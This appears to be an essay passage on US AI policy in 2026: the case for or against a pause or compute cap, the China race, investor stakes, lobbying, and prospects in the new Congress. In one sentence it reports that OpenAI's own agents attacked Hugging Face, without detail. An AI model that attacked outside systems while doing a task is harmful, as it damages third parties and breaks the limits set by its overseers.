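In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries gain little by abandoning safety rules to win an AI race. One reason is that leads don't last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems, for example, shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules needn't slow innovation, and that racing makes every country less secure by spreading dangerous capabilities.

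The point about short leads is a convincing reply to people who expect speed to bring lasting dominance, but it also means that a country that paused alone would soon fall behind. The point about innovation supports safety rules much more than it supports a cap, because a cap is meant to slow development.

In September, Trump said the American lead over China in AI was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If he is right, American companies could stop for six months and still be ahead, which undermines his main objection to a short pause. A pause of several years would still need China's agreement.

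Trump has also said, incorrectly, that China has no guardrails. Since 2023, China has required providers of public chatbots to pass security assessments and register their algorithms. Those rules mostly control the systems' output and how people use them, so the United States can't infer from them whether China would accept a cap.

### Money in the markets and in politics

Frudd reports that after the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News he was open to "reasonable" rules on AI, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Investors have a lot to lose. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, more than 2% of American GDP, mostly in AI infrastructure.

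The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That exaggerates how much the economy depends on AI, because companies import many of the chips, and other industries might have grown more if data centres hadn't been competing with them for electricity and loans. A sudden stop in data-centre construction could still cause a recession.

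How much value a slowdown would destroy depends on its length. Suppose investors value the future profits from AI at $10 trillion and want a return of 10% a year. If all those profits arrived a year late, they would be worth

10 / 1.1 ≈ $9.1 trillion,

a loss of about $0.9 trillion. Nvidia alone lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned on 12 November, and he got his job back 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. A ten-year delay would cost about $6 trillion on the same assumptions.

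Share prices might fall further than this if investors saw a short pause as the start of a long one. But companies would save some money by not training new models, and they could keep selling their current ones. A serious accident would also hurt investors, so a shareholder who expected one might prefer a delay.

The industry also spends heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who want light national rules. Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

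The AI industry's campaign spending didn't keep its critics out of Congress. New members include Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, and William Lawrence of Michigan, who called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Campaign spending probably has more influence over the details of a bill, which few voters follow, than over an issue as prominent as data centres.

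### Would slowing down do more harm than good?

Even without rivals or investors to worry about, a slowdown could cost lives by delaying medical progress. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose more capable AI would eventually lead to treatments that prevented one death in 20. Each year of delay would then cost 3 million lives. If a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, the year would be worth it if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than

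3 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.04 percentage points.

That is a small reduction for anyone who puts the risk at 10%, but a year's delay achieves it only if the time is used to make AI safer. If researchers learned nothing during the delay, the same danger would arrive a year later, and the 3 million people would have died without any reduction in the risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a stronger case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all 60 million deaths a year, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to be justified. Bostrom still sees a case for a short pause late in development, when researchers have the actual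 system to study.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell instead compares what the companies are doing to Russian roulette, according to WPXI. Unlike most surgical patients, most people haven't agreed to this risk. Bostrom's calculation also counts only people alive today. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay to protect them.

Some medical progress could continue under a cap. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its developers a Nobel Prize, took far less than 10²⁵ operations to train. A compute cap would still allow tools like this, but it might prevent a general-purpose model that could run a whole research programme.

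Bessent used the argument that defenders need the best AI when he told CNBC that AI attacks come from Chinese models and that American companies therefore have to stay at the frontier. He is wrong about where attacks come from, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face and one hacker used Anthropic's Claude Code against South Korean banks. Competition with China is a reason to oppose only a pause that China doesn't join.

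A cap could also concentrate power, either in officials who abuse it or in the companies that lead when it begins. But this risk isn't clearly a reason to keep racing. Only a few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, and the first to build a superintelligence it could control would have far more power than a company with a protected market for today's models.

### Trump's veto and the new Congress

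The American government did very little to slow AI in 2026. In September, Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" (The Korea Times, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*) and warnings about an AI takeover "a hoax" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

Later that month, he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Its main measures, including internal and external safety auditors, are voluntary, though it leaves open the possibility of regulation. It does not require any company to slow down. The audits could build some trust between rivals if the auditors published enough detail.

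Congress was also slow to act, and the attack on Hugging Face evidently didn't change that. Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass his "kill switch" bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can prevent, and the Senate blocked it. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that the House planned to go home until early November, although some Democrats wanted to stay and pass safeguards first.

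Trump changed his tone after Republicans lost the midterm elections, telling CBS's *60 Minutes* that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they didn't put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express's *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that he also said he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety. But before the election, he had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost.

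Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House in January and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will still need Republican votes to pass most laws, and even more to override a veto.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
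| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Some Republicans do want limits. Senator Josh Hawley told the Associated Press he wanted to be sure frontier models wouldn't "blow up the internet and/or the world". John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and thought guardrails needn't harm America's ability to stay ahead. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus.

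The Senate also voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a related bill, which would change the permit process and protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. But lowering electricity bills is much easier for both parties to support than stopping AI development.

The White House and Democrats may agree mainly on measures that wouldn't slow AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Addressing these issues doesn't require a cap on AI capabilities. The Standard reports that an executive order rules out mandatory licences before companies release new models. An approval system would therefore reverse Trump's policy.

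Democrats disagree about who should write AI laws. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, supported a joint committee of both chambers. Such disputes could delay a law past the months after an accident, when it would be easiest to pass.

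Lawmakers also haven't settled whether a national law should override state AI laws, which is called preemption. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been less willing to override the states, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Companies want one set of rules, so Democrats could offer them preemption in return for strict national limits. If Democrats settled for weak limits, they would also lose the stronger state laws.

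States may act first, since Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. But the main state laws on frontier AI so far, in California and New York, require safety plans and incident reports. If a state tried to cap training, developers could also move that work to another state.

The European Union moved in the other direction in July 2026, when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. These rules restrict how AI is used, and the separate duties on general-purpose models remained, so the postponement has little direct effect on the pace of frontier AI. But it shows that legislators can weaken a limit before it takes effect, which makes the last of the five conditions harder to meet.

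Insiders' predictions for American AI legislation range from gloomy to fairly hopeful. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that in mid-September Kennedy said passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the final weeks of the old Congress. No bill passed before the midterms. In December Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that even Trump may be persuadable because he "changes his mind every day". None of them gave a probability for a binding cap, and a law that required only audits would fulfil Purser's prediction.
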